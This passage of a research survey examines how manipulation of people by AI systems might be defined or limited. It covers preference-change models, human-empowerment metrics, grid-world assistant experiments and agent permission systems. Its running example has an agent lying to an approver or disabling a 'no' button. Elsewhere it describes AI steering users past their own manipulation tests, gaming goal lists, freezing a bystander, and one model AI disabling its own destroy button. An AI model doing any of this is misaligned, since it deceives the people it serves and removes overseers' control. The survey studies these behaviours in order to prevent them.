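Constrained real-time reward forbids influence, which in most of the paper's examples leaves the AI able only to do nothing. ParetoUD is more permissive. It allows influence that every possible self finds at least as good as inaction. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other policy can improve on for one self without making another worse off. A language tutor would pass if the pupil valued the lessons both before and after learning the language, but a single possible self who regretted the lessons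 would rule them out. Privileged reward avoids this problem if the designer picks the right self, but the objective was supposed to settle which self that is.

### The same numbers in two stories

Diana is tired. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which would give her energy, or do nothing, which would leave her tired. When tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When energised, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired.

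These rewards and transitions are the same as Bob's. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and would not want anyone to convert Bob. If an AI system were placed in one of the two situations at random, any objective based only on the mathematical structure would have to treat them alike, and so would get at least one of them wrong. Carroll, Foote and colleagues don't insist that nudging Diana is right, since it may be paternalistic. They claim that if the right answers differ, the model doesn't capture the difference. A DR-MDP can't distinguish welcome influence from unwelcome influence, just as an MDP can't distinguish a slippery floor from a person who moves the mouse.

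One could object that the model leaves something out, such as the fact that Bob's new beliefs are presumably false. The paper considers an objective that rates each step as the person would if their beliefs were correct, and this helps in the publishing example. Suppose the approver rates publication at −5 before hearing from the agent, and at 5 after hearing either the true reason or the lie. An objective that uses only these ratings has to treat the two messages alike. But an approver who knew all the facts would rate publication at 5 if the client really needed the file, and at −5 if the only argument for publishing was a legal clearance that never happened.

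Correct beliefs don't settle Diana's case, because both Dianas may know everything about exercise and still disagree about whether the trainer should bother her. The designer also has to know which beliefs are correct, and this is easier to judge for a legal clearance than for politics.

### Whether manipulation has a precise definition

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes (2026) suspects that there may be no precise concept of manipulation. An *ontology* here is a set of basic concepts for describing the world, and *corrigibility* is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Byrnes studies how to give a future AI motives loosely like human social ones, such as wanting people to feel good and wanting to respect their norms. The worry is that the AI would gradually put the first motive ahead of the second. It might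 shift people's norms little by little until they accepted a future of nothing but artificial pleasure. A precise concept of manipulation could prevent this if it held up under pressure from a very capable AI.

Byrnes argues that the everyday concept of manipulation can't separate it from good advice because the concept depends on a mistaken picture of free will. When people's movements surprise us but reliably lead to some result, we imagine a self inside them that wants the result, and we treat this wanting as having no earlier cause. If someone lies to you about what a button does and you press it, the act seems to trace back to their will instead of yours. Explanations that involve no other person can also seem to threaten free will, weakening it if they make a choice more likely and removing it if they make the choice certain. For example, learning that a hormone from your empty stomach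 made you want lunch can make the wish feel slightly less your own.

An AI that predicted people very well would see all their choices, and even their deepest desires, as the product of circumstances it could alter. Byrnes compares this to the way the moon seems to follow us at night. Someone who plots lunar trajectories for NASA still has that impression on the walk home but doesn't use it at work. Similarly, an AI might keep the ordinary concept of manipulation but plan with a more accurate model of people that doesn't include it.

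Whether people call influence "counsel" or "manipulation" tends to depend on whether they like it. Byrnes cites books with titles like *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, which avoid the word "manipulate". An AI that disliked manipulation might likewise keep changing people's desires and call it helpful advice.

Abram Demski has suggested formalizing the intuition about unpredictability by defining an agent as something whose results are easier to predict than its actions. For example, a novice may expect a chess grandmaster to win without being able to predict the moves. Byrnes replies that a person brainwashed by an AI into wanting paperclips could pursue them in clever and surprising ways, and would still count as an agent by this definition.

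The argument about free will is weaker than it looks, because a concept can start from a mistaken picture and still have a sound version. A commenter on Byrnes's post describes deception without mentioning free will: one party says something false, this predictably gives another party a false belief, and the second party acts on it in a way that suits the first. That is close to the causal definition of deception, which works even if every choice has a cause. Byrnes accepts that a concept can have a sound version despite its mistaken origin, and says the discussion of free will is only background for a review of the candidate rules.

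### What the person would otherwise have wanted

One candidate rule compares the person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Max Harms proposed, as a stopgap, penalising any difference, while admitting that this would discourage an AI from talking about the history of philosophy. Byrnes thought the problem was worse, because even plain facts can change what a person wants.

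Harms answered in the comments that the rule should protect people's final goals and leave their plans open to change. An AI may tell Harms that the store is closed, even though this makes him give up going there. It shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. This relies on the distinction Yudkowsky (2007) discusses in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* between what we want for its own sake and what we want as a means to something else. Someone who plans to drive to the supermarket for chocolate usually won't go if they learn that the chocolate has run out, but they still want chocolate.

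Byrnes then added a note to the post saying that the original criticism might be overstated. The reply does avoid the rule's worst consequence, but it depends on people's goals dividing neatly into ends and means. Richard Ngo doubts that they do in *An analogy that points at one way I think the instrumental/terminal goal distinction is confused*. Ngo suggests that we start with some early values, that our strategies for achieving them become goals themselves, and that these goals produce further strategies. Goals would then differ in how easily we can replace them and in which ones have power over others. On that account, the pigs and the store would differ only in degree.

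In the publishing example, Harms's rule allows the agent to give the true reason, because learning that a client needs the file changes the approver's plan without changing what they care about. But it also allows the lie, which changes the plan in the same way, so the rule needs a separate ban on deception. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks deference to people, truthfulness and low impact as separate terms in the agent's objective.

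Another rule would compare the influence with what the person would conclude after unlimited time to reflect in good conditions. Influence would count as counsel if it moved the person towards those conclusions and as manipulation if it moved them away. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering but asks whether the result is well defined, whether a person would go mad given infinite time, and how many people would arrive at true beliefs. An AI that followed someone's imagined conclusions might also ignore what they were telling it now. And if the approver would have decided to publish after long reflection, the rule would count the lie about the legal department as counsel.

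A commenter on Byrnes's post sketches a more elaborate version, based on ideas from the Alignment Research Center. The AI considers all the actions it could take and the future selves the person would have after each one. These selves can ask an honest AI what happened in the other futures. The AI takes an action only if these selves approve of it on the whole. For example, it might be able to show someone an advertisement so persuasive that they would want to fill the world with paperclips. Most of their future selves never saw the advertisement and would hate the result, so the AI doesn't show it.

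This method fixes the main fault of final reward, which lets a converted person approve their own conversion. If one of ten possible actions would convert Bob, the nine unconverted Bobs can outvote the converted one. But if seven of the ten would convert him, the converted Bobs win. The commenter acknowledges that the method needs a reasonable way to weight the possible actions and combine the selves' opinions. The theorems about power-seeking had a similar problem with counting states.

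Another commenter suggests asking which changes of mind the person would trust in advance, and calls those *legitimate*. A chess novice doesn't know what move a grandmaster will make but would be happy to copy it. People often trust their own future opinions in the same way, though not the ones they will have when drunk. Many people avoid heroin because they expect to enjoy it and want more. On this test, Bob's conversion is illegitimate if he wouldn't trust a conspiracy theorist's judgement. Diana, even when tired, might say that she thinks more clearly after exercise.

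Legitimacy is the most promising way to separate the two stories, because it uses a fact about Bob and Diana that their ratings leave out. Carroll, Foote and colleagues note that their model has no explicit way to record what people think about changes in their own preferences, and suggest adding one. Trust in advance is imperfect evidence, though, because some people agree to coaching or therapy and later feel manipulated, as a third commenter points out. The commenter who proposed legitimacy expects a full account of legitimacy to be as complicated as human values.

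### Having no stake in the answer

A designer could avoid choosing a comparison by making the AI indifferent to what the person ends up wanting. The AI would provide relevant information without selecting it to push the person's desires in any direction. Byrnes says this fits our intuitions well but would make the AI a poor teacher. A teacher explaining something new and difficult, such as a flaw in an AI safety plan, has to notice where the listener is confused and keep trying until they understand. That means caring about what the listener comes to believe, and changing people's beliefs often changes their desires.

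One commenter proposes that the AI should aim for people to fully understand its evidence and arguments, but not for them to accept its conclusion. In the publishing example, the agent would explain until the approver could say why the client needs the file, then stop, even if the approver still refused. This answers most of Byrnes's objection, since a good teacher can want a student to follow an argument without needing them to agree. But the agent could still choose which arguments to explain, so an approver might fully understand three reasons for publishing the file and never hear about the salaries in it.

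Another commenter would test whether the outcome depends on who is listening. An AI that wants a future full of pink ponies will adapt its arguments until anyone, even someone who hates horses, agrees to that future. We can predict the result without knowing anything about the listener, whereas to predict the result of honest advice, we would need to know what the listener cares about. If the agent gives ten approvers the true reason, those who put their colleagues' privacy first may refuse. An agent that tailors a lie to each approver could get all ten approvals.

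This is one of the few proposals that would make the difference between the two routes measurable. However, good advice sometimes leads everyone to the same answer, as when someone warns people that their building is on fire. The commenter recognises this difficulty and leaves open how much the outcome should depend on the listener.

Byrnes also rejects limiting the AI's overall impact. Changing a person's goals usually has large effects, so an impact penalty would discourage it, but telling them an important truth can have equally large effects. A similar problem led attainable utility preservation to give the true reason and an equally persuasive lie the same penalty.

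### Learning the idea from the AI's own case

An AI might instead work out what manipulation is by considering what it would not want done to itself. Byrnes finds a suggestion of this kind in Cannell (2022), *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, which argues that much of the complexity of human values emerges from a general drive for empowerment. Byrnes doubts that what the AI learned this way would apply to people. An AI that wants paperclips will resist anyone who tries to change that goal, because changing it would lead to fewer paperclips. People often don't know what they want in the long run, and when they object to manipulation, they are partly objecting to interference with how they find out.

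Cannell replied that this was not quite the proposal, but agreed that an AI seeking only its own empowerment would be dangerous. An AI that sought to empower people might also find that manipulating them was the best way to increase their long-term potential. Cannell regards this as a trade-off for any approach to alignment, and one that parents already face. That is a fair answer to the charge that empowerment is uniquely flawed, but it implies that empowering people and not manipulating them are different goals.

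John Wentworth gives a stronger reason to expect a precise concept. A general problem-solver has to split problems into smaller ones and assign them to different parts of itself. A part working on one subproblem could often do better by taking over another part and replacing its goal. If the parts did this constantly, the system could never finish a complicated plan. Any general intelligence with this structure must therefore have some way to keep its parts from manipulating each other, and Wentworth guesses that different systems would converge on the same one. *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?*, by Wentworth and David Lorell, starts from the related idea that people make plans with gaps they expect to fill later. It describes a corrigible system as one that people can sensibly think of as a tool.

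Byrnes questions whether minds have such parts. Suppose you want to look nice tonight and need to dry a wool sweater within ten minutes, but the only way is to use a very hot dryer, which would shrink it. You wouldn't give up on looking nice just to get the sweater dry, because that goal stays at the back of your mind while you think about the dryer. One commenter answered that people do lose sight of their larger goals, and another that the puzzle remains even if a mind handles one subproblem at a time. Something keeps people from treating their future selves in certain ways. Someone who wants to remember to buy food may set a reminder, but won't seriously consider making themselves vomit so that they will be hungrier and buy more.

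Wentworth calls the argument "frustratingly non-constructive" because it gives a reason to think a definition exists but doesn't supply one. The argument may also fit advice poorly. Each part of a planner gets its subgoal from the larger plan, so leaving the part alone means leaving its subgoal unchanged. But a person who asks for advice may want help deciding what their goal should be. A rule that only protected existing goals would have the same drawback as Harms's stopgap.

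### Relying on human judgement

Designers may not need a definition if an AI can learn which kinds of influence people accept. People recognise many clear cases without one, and most would classify the true reason as advice and the lie as manipulation. Wei Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, describes a similar approach by the researcher Paul Christiano, which depends on people already having a rough notion of being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control. Even a formal scheme may depend on learning. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* describes its remaining challenge as "data coverage and generalization", and reward hacking then depends on how good the evaluations are.

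Several commenters on Byrnes's post think learned judgement would be good enough. One suggests that a user could tell an obedient AI not to do anything the user would consider manipulation, and to report anything the user might object to. An AI that liked pink ponies would then have to admit that it planned to keep describing futures in ways that made ponies sound wonderful, and the user could allow or forbid this. On this view, the AI would use its full intelligence to work out what the user would consider manipulation, so it would not look for loopholes.

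Another commenter doubts that the user would get to make that choice. An AI that wanted ponies enough could steer the conversation so that the user never asked the question, or arrange for someone else to ask it. Each step could pass the user's own test for manipulation, even though the user would be appalled to see the whole sequence from outside. The two commenters disagree mainly about what the AI wants. The first is probably right if the AI cares more about following instructions than about ponies, but an AI that cares more about ponies would treat the user's standards as an obstacle to get around.

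Byrnes grants that learned judgement is the obvious approach and offers no view on how well it would work for language models. For the human-like AI in the post, Byrnes objects that people's judgement can change. If the AI learns what is acceptable from human culture and also influences that culture, it can slowly shift the standard it is supposed to follow. Byrnes is unsure how serious this would be, because an AI that had learned to dislike manipulation might notice its effect on the culture and stop.

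## Does measuring people's own power solve the problem?

A designer could reward an AI for how much people are able to do, instead of defining manipulation. Such an AI would have a reason not to lie to people or lock doors on them, since both make people less able to get what they might want. But the measures proposed so far don't detect when an AI changes what somebody wants, and an assistant that increases one person's power can reduce another's.

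### Empowerment

Byrnes doubts that the everyday idea of empowerment has a precise definition, but a narrower technical definition exists. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a quantity that any creature would do well to increase. They noticed that sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's status in its group and money in a person's bank account all give the creature more options. From the start, the idea covered influence over others as well as over things, since a chimpanzee's status depends on other chimpanzees.

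They treated the world as a communication channel. An agent sends a signal by acting and receives whatever it perceives some steps later. Its *empowerment* is the capacity of this channel, meaning the most information about its actions that could get through:

empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

*A* is the agent's sequence of actions and *S* is the later state, as the agent perceives it. *I*(*A*; *S*) is their *mutual information*, the number of bits that *S* reveals about *A* on average. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

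In the publishing example, an approver with a working "yes" and "no" has 1 bit of empowerment, because the result shows which button they pressed. If the agent disables "no", the result is always the same, so the approver's empowerment is 0. The mouse on the icy floor, which slides the wrong way one time in four, has about 0.19 bits.

The formula doesn't account for people's goals. If the agent secretly swaps the approver's buttons, so that "yes" withholds the file and "no" publishes it, the approver gets the opposite of what they wanted. But they still have 1 bit, because you can tell from the result which button they pressed just as well as before.

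*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that makes a worse mistake. A person has three steps in which to reach one of four possible goals. The robot can let them reach any of the four, which gives them about 3.7 bits of empowerment. It can instead block all four and give them a board of seven working switches that have no effect on anything they might want. They can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives them 3 × log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 9 bits, so a robot that maximises empowerment chooses the board.

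### Counting the goals a person could reach

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham put goals into the measure itself in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. The power of a person in state *s* is

*W*(*s*) = log<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>*g*</sub> *V*(*s*, *g*)<sup>ζ</sup>

A goal *g* is a set of situations the person might want to bring about, and the sum is over every such goal. *V*(*s*, *g*) is the probability that they would reach *g* if they tried. The sum resembles POWER, which measures an AI's own options across many possible goals, but it applies to people and allows for their mistakes. The AI needs only a model of how people with each goal would behave, and doesn't try to find out which goal a person really has.

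The exponent ζ (zeta) controls how much reliability matters. These are some results with ζ = 2:

| Situation | Sum | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A choice between two certain outcomes | 1² + 1² = 2 | 1 bit |
| A choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes | 4 × (1/2)² = 1 | 0 bits |
| One certain outcome and no choice | 1² = 1 | 0 bits |
| One coin toss and no choice | 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2 | −1 bit |

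Someone choosing between two coin tosses has 1 bit of empowerment, because the outcome shows which coin they tossed. Under the new measure, they have no more power than someone who has no choice but knows what will happen. If ζ were 1, the new measure would also give them 1 bit, and the AI would have less reason to make people's options dependable.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives this formula from a list of requirements. For example, adding a goal that a person can't reach should make no difference, and the power from two unrelated situations should add up. A more debatable requirement is that moving some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one should increase power. Suppose someone has a 0.5 chance of succeeding as an accountant and a 0.5 chance of succeeding as a novelist. If an AI changes these chances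 to 0.9 and 0.1, the sum rises from 0.5 to 0.82, even if the person wanted to be a novelist.

### Protecting a person's last choice

To combine the power of several people, the AI tries to keep this total low:

Σ<sub>*h*</sub> 2<sup>−ξ*W*<sub>*h*</sub></sup>

*W*<sub>*h*</sub> is the power of person *h*, and ξ (xi) sets how much the AI favours people who have little power. With ξ = 1, a person with 0 bits adds 1 to the total, a person with 1 bit adds 1/2 and a person with 2 bits adds 1/4. Taking away someone's last choice between two things therefore raises the total by 1/2. Giving more power to another person who has 1 bit lowers the total by less than 1/2, however much the AI gives, so it can't make up for the loss.

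But gains to two other people can outweigh the loss of one person's last binary choice. Raising two people from 1 bit to 3 bits lowers the total by 3/8 each, or 3/4 in all. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to *k* people who have 1 bit each cannot outweigh one person's last binary choice if *k* is at most 2<sup>ξ</sup> − 1. With ξ = 1, that is one person. Protecting the choice against gains to eight billion people would require a ξ of about 33, and the AI would then give almost no weight to anyone except those with the least power.

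### What the robot does

In the 2025 paper's one experiment, a robot and a person share a small grid. The person wants to reach a square behind a locked door, but the robot doesn't know this and counts every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the person's way. This is a good result for a robot that didn't know the person's goal, but in a grid this small, almost any measure of access would favour opening the door.

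The other test situations are worked out by calculation. In one, the AI decides how many options to offer a person who sometimes chooses wrongly. The best number is (*e*<sup>β</sup> − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person picks what suits their goal. If β and ζ are both 2, the AI offers about six options, whereas an AI that maximised empowerment would offer as many as it could.

In another example, a person orders the AI to do one of two tasks and presses the wrong button 10% of the time. Heitzig and Potham find that the AI should ask for confirmation once. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, one confirmation raises the person's score for either goal from about 0.89 to 0.964. A second lowers it slightly, to 0.958, because of the delay and the chance that the person mistakenly cancels a correct order.

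The AI also has a pause button and a button that destroys it. For most settings of the model, it leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because permanently losing the AI's help would permanently reduce the person's power. Unlike the agent in the publishing example, which disabled a button to get its own way, this AI removes an option to protect the person's power, but the person has no say in whether the exchange is worth it.

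### A locked door and a false belief

Suppose a person could go to a library or an archive, which gives them 1 bit of power. If an AI locks the archive, they have 0 bits. If the AI leaves the archive open but convinces them that the archive has closed for good, they won't go there even if they want to, so they again have 0 bits. The measure treats both as the same loss of ability, so the AI has the same reason to avoid either.

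It also does fairly well on the publishing example. Suppose the legal department hasn't cleared the file, and the approver might have any of three goals: to make the file public, to keep it private, or to keep it private unless the department has cleared it. An approver with the third goal refuses unless somebody tells them the file has been cleared. The table shows the probability that the approver reaches each goal.

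| What the agent does | Public | Private | Private unless cleared | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.58 bits |
| Gives the true reason | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.58 bits |
| Offers payment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.58 bits |
| Tells the lie | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Changes the setting | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Disables the "no" button | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

The true reason costs the approver nothing, the lie costs them something, and the two routes that take the decision away cost them everything. If the approver might also want to give clients what they need, the true reason would increase their power. This is closer to how people sort the routes than any penalty on the agent's own abilities came. (The row for payment assumes that an approver who wants the file private turns the money down.)

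Much of this result depends on the designer's choice of goals. Without the third goal on the list, the lie would not reduce the approver's measured power, because an approver who wants the file private refuses whatever they hear. A long and varied list makes such gaps less likely, since most lies interfere with some goal. The designer still has to list the people whose power is measured, and the AI needs a model that correctly predicts how people act on what they hear.

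Some lies would even raise the score. Heitzig and Potham expect that their AI might give people false beliefs about one another when true beliefs would leave them less able to reach their goals. Suppose two neighbours could build a bridge together, but each expects the other not to turn up. If an AI falsely tells each of them that the other has promised to help, they build the bridge and can both reach everything on the far bank. Heitzig and Potham suggest an extra penalty for leaving people with wrong expectations of each other. They also say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, since the AI would cause them only when doing so increases people's power overall.

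### Changing what a person wants

Now suppose the AI persuades someone who wanted to visit the archive to prefer the library. They could still reach either one if they wanted to, so their power is 1 bit both before and after. The formula has no term for a person's actual goal, so a change of goal doesn't change the result unless it also affects what the person can do.

An AI that only maximises the measure gains nothing by changing anyone's goals. The danger arises when it also has another task. Heitzig and Potham mention that a designer could use their measure as a limit on an AI that pursues something else. An agent rewarded for publishing files, and forbidden to reduce the approver's power, could gradually persuade the approver to want every file published. The approver could still refuse, so their measured power would stay the same.

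Heitzig and Potham also propose a middle way, in which the AI forms beliefs about what each person wants and gives likelier goals more weight. That would make the AI more useful, but it could also give it a reason to change people's goals. Suppose the library is always open and the archive is open half the time. If the AI is 90% sure that someone wants the archive, the weighted sum with ζ = 2 is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.325. If it persuades them to prefer the library and becomes 90% sure that they do, the sum is 0.925. An AI that expects to use its updated beliefs to score later situations can therefore nearly triple the sum without changing the archive's hours.

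Something similar could happen with the list of possible goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention a companion manuscript on how an AI with this kind of objective can manipulate the choice of its own list. If an AI could drop difficult goals from the list or add easy ones, it could raise its score without helping anybody.

### Making people more rational

The measure rewards an AI for improving people's decisions as well as their circumstances. When someone chooses between two options in the model, their probability of picking the one that suits their goal is *e*<sup>β</sup>/(*e*<sup>β</sup> + 1). Raising β from 1 to 3 increases this probability from 73% to 95%. With ζ = 2, that change raises the person's power from 0.10 to 0.86 bits, although they still have the same two options.

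The 2025 paper lets β depend on the situation and acknowledges that this will give the AI an incentive to bring about situations where β is higher. An AI could raise β by teaching someone or letting them sleep, but also by nagging them to stop drinking or putting something in their coffee that helps them concentrate. The formula doesn't account for whether the person agreed to any of this.

However, the measure can distinguish between the two stories, which the model of changing rewards could not do. Nudging Diana to exercise would score well, because she can probably reach more of her goals when she has energy. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist would score badly if false beliefs made him worse at getting what he wants. Many people would agree with both results, but perhaps not with the reason for them. If the AI could instead recruit Bob into a disciplined movement that made him more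 effective at everything, his conversion would count as an improvement.

### Non-obstruction

Turner suggested a related criterion, *non-obstruction*, which considers each goal separately instead of adding goals together. The designer chooses a set of goals that people might have and compares how well people could achieve each one with the AI switched on and off. The AI is non-obstructive if switching it on doesn't make people do worse on any goal in the set.

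Non-obstruction is stricter than maximising a sum. Suppose a person can reach two rooms, and an AI opens three more but bricks up one of the original two. The person can now reach four rooms instead of two, so their power rises from 1 bit to 2. Non-obstruction rules this out, because anyone who wanted the bricked-up room is worse off than if the AI had stayed off. Locking a door and lying about it both fail the test for the same reason.

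Non-obstruction can also detect a change of goal if the modeller judges the outcome by the person's original goal. If the AI persuades someone who wanted to visit the archive to visit the library instead, they never reach the archive, as they would have with the AI off. But a teacher fails the same test if a pupil learns enough about a career to give it up. The initial-reward objective had the same fault in the case of Derek, the reluctant poet.

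### When an assistant serves only one person

An AI may increase its user's power at the expense of people nearby. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five-by-five grids containing a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal square, which moved whenever they reached it. The assistant's training rewarded it only for helping the user.

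They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant, and measured how much the bystander's actions influenced where the bystander would be three steps later. An assistant *disempowered* the bystander if this influence was lower over the episode than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often that happened when the assistant maximised the user's empowerment and when it worked out the user's goal and helped achieve it.

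| What the assistant could do | Maximised the user's empowerment | Inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues count the layouts where the bystander's power fell but don't report the average size of the fall. Their definition counts any fall, so the rates near 50% are hard to interpret, because two assistants acting at random would differ in either direction about equally often. The gap between 27% and 96% is much harder to attribute to chance. They think the assistant that inferred the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it. The other assistant's calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to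 interfere.

In the layouts where the bystander lost most, the assistants took power away in several ways. One stood on the bystander's goal square. Another arranged the boxes to leave a narrow gap and stood in it. A third left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. That last case counts as disempowerment only because the baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random, which would sometimes have let the bystander out. It would not have counted if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing.

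All these methods were physical, and nobody in the grid could talk. The measure would apply equally to an assistant that told the bystander their goal had moved, if the bystander believed it and stopped heading for the original location.

Rewarding the assistant for both the user's and the bystander's empowerment helped. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 other layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander. Giving both people equal weight raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The assistant also needs to know what each bystander can do, which gets harder with more bystanders. Unlike Heitzig and Potham's total, a plain sum of people's empowerment gives no special protection to someone stuck in a corner.

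Neither approach separates power over things from power over people. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to divide resources equally between two people if each person's power grows in proportion to their resources. They find such proportional growth plausible for money that someone can use to pay others to make choices in their favour. The measure therefore includes a person's ability to hire others as well as their ability to open a door. Heitzig and Potham leave people's influence over one another's power to future research.

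## Can permission systems limit what an agent does through people?

Permission systems can stop an agent from doing something itself, but they can't reliably stop it from getting a person to do the same thing. They can limit whom the agent contacts, what kind of message it sends and whose name it uses. Companies that run AI agents already use permission systems, which don't require a measure of human power or a definition of manipulation.

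### What permissions cover

An agent built on a language model acts by calling *tools*, which are programs that search the web, open a file or send an email. Whoever runs the agent can give it a fixed list of tools, let it read a folder but not write to it, or cap what it spends. They can also make the software wait for a person to confirm a consequential act, such as deleting a database.

The software around the model enforces permission restrictions. An agent with no tool for changing the publish setting can't call one, however much reward it would get for doing so. An instruction not to change the setting is weaker, because the agent may ignore or misread it.

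The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, added labels for tools in 2025. A tool's maker can mark it as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or open to the outside world. These labels are hints, and software shouldn't rely on them unless they come from a trusted source. None of them shows whether a person will read the result, so a tool that emails an approver could have the same labels as one that adds a row to an outside database. Both tools write something, delete nothing and reach the outside world.

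### Permission and authority

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) uses two programs, Alice and Bob, to show how a program's authority can exceed its permissions. Alice has permission to read a password file, but Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission. This authority depends on Alice's permission to read the file and to talk to Bob, but also on Alice's behaviour. If Alice kept the text private, Bob would have the same permissions but less authority.

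The approver in the publishing example is in Alice's position, and the agent is in Bob's.

Alice and Bob are both programs, and Miller and Shapiro explain that they use human names "to encourage anthropomorphism". Their model puts actual people in an external world that programs can affect only through devices. A modeller who wants to include the approver has to add that person to the network, where they look just like the filter that passes routine files automatically. So the distinction between permission and authority captures influence that a list of permissions leaves out, but it doesn't separate influence through people from influence through things.

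Permissions are fairly easy to check because they form a network, with an arrow from each program to everything it may use. Programs can pass their access on to one another, but two parts of the network with no connection between them stay unconnected, because no program has access to both and could link them. If no chain of arrows leads from the agent to the file, the agent can't affect it by any permitted means, but if there is a chain, the agent might be able to.

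Miller and Shapiro call this an *arrangement-only* bound, because it ignores how anyone behaves. A *partially behavioural* bound uses some facts about behaviour to rule out more. In the publishing example, the arrangement-only bound gives a "maybe" for both the true reason and the lie, because both follow the same chain from the agent through the approver to the file. If we know the approver always phones the legal department before believing it has cleared a file, the lie becomes a "no" and the true reason remains a "maybe". This second bound separates the two routes using the approver's habits, since the agent's permissions are the same in both cases.

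Permissions also cannot stop an agent from making up a lie. Miller and Shapiro treat data as limited by knowledge rather than permission. A program can have any number it can work out, even somebody's private key. The same is true of sentences, so a permission system can only control where the agent sends them.

Under the principle of least authority, each program gets only the access it needs. A game of Solitaire has to draw in its window, respond to the player and perhaps save a file, but on an ordinary computer it could also read the user's email and sell the contents. A copy command that receives the names of two files needs access to every file the user might name, because it has to look them up. If it received the two files already open, it could do the same job with access to nothing else. By analogy, an agent could get a channel to one approver about one file instead of a whole email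 account.

*Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions of both terms, using a small model of a programming language. It distinguishes current from eventual bounds, and bounds based on the network's layout from bounds based on behaviour. Eventual bounds matter for persuasion because an agent without permission may gain it later by convincing an administrator. Behavioural bounds are harder to apply to people than to programs, since there is no code to inspect that shows which messages would convince an administrator.

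### Closing the five routes

The table shows which routes to publication remain open as the operator of the agent adds restrictions.

| Restrictions on the agent | Change the setting | Give the true reason | Tell the lie | Pay the approver | Disable the "no" button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Can't write to the publish setting | Closed | Open | Open | Open | Open |
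| Also can't spend money or edit the approval page | Closed | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Also can't send messages | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |

In every row, the permissions either allow both the true reason and the lie or block both, because both are messages to the same person. An agent with no budget can still promise the approver a payment, which may work just as well as an actual payment until the approver asks for the money.

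The setup in the last row is harder to achieve than it looks. Suppose the agent has no messaging tool but is allowed to rename files. It could falsely add "cleared by legal" to a file's name, and the approver would see this in the list of files awaiting a decision. Anything the agent can write and a person will read can serve as a message. Closing every such channel would also stop the agent from telling the approver useful facts, such as that a client needs the file tonight.

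### Asking a person to confirm

Confirmation requests don't fully solve this problem. They stop the agent from acting until a person agrees, but that person decides partly based on what the agent tells them. In the publishing example, the approver's "yes" is already a confirmation, and the agent gets it by lying.

How easily an agent can mislead the person approving an action depends largely on who writes the request. If the agent writes it, the request may include the claim that the legal department has cleared the file. If the software builds it from the action, the request can show the real file name, where the file will go and how many people will be able to read it. The agent can't misstate those facts, though it can still mislead the approver about anything the software doesn't know, such as why the client wants the file.

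Asking an approver to confirm a decision doesn't help much if the agent has lied to them. In Heitzig and Potham's model, one confirmation protected a person who sometimes pressed the wrong button. But an approver who has been deceived intends to approve the action, and will confirm it when asked again.

Checking claims is more useful, because even occasional checks can remove the advantage of lying. Suppose the true reason persuades the approver 80% of the time and the lie 95% of the time, as before, but the approver now checks one claim in six with the legal department and refuses the request if the claim is false. The lie then works about 79% of the time (5/6 × 95%), so the agent does slightly better by giving the true reason.

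The calculation assumes that the agent gets only one try. If the approver checks nine claims in ten, a single lie has a 9.5% chance of success. But if the agent can return under ten different names, and the approver treats each as a stranger, the chance that at least one lie succeeds is 1 − 0.905<sup>10</sup>, or about 63%. An approver's caution therefore protects them much better when the agent can't invent new identities.

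The operator could require confirmation for every action, but someone who approves two hundred harmless requests a day will probably stop reading them. A second AI model wouldn't get tired, but it would still depend on what the agent tells it, since AI reviewers, too, approved many more flawed requests when another agent tried to deceive them.

### The scale of causal impact

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who give a lower rating to agents that act only through people, combine the type of environment with a degree of causal impact, which has four levels:

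- *Observation only*: the agent can't change anything.
- *Minor*: its effects are usually local and temporary.
- *Intermediate*: it can make substantial and lasting changes.
- *Comprehensive*: it can reshape its environment in many ways, approaching full control.

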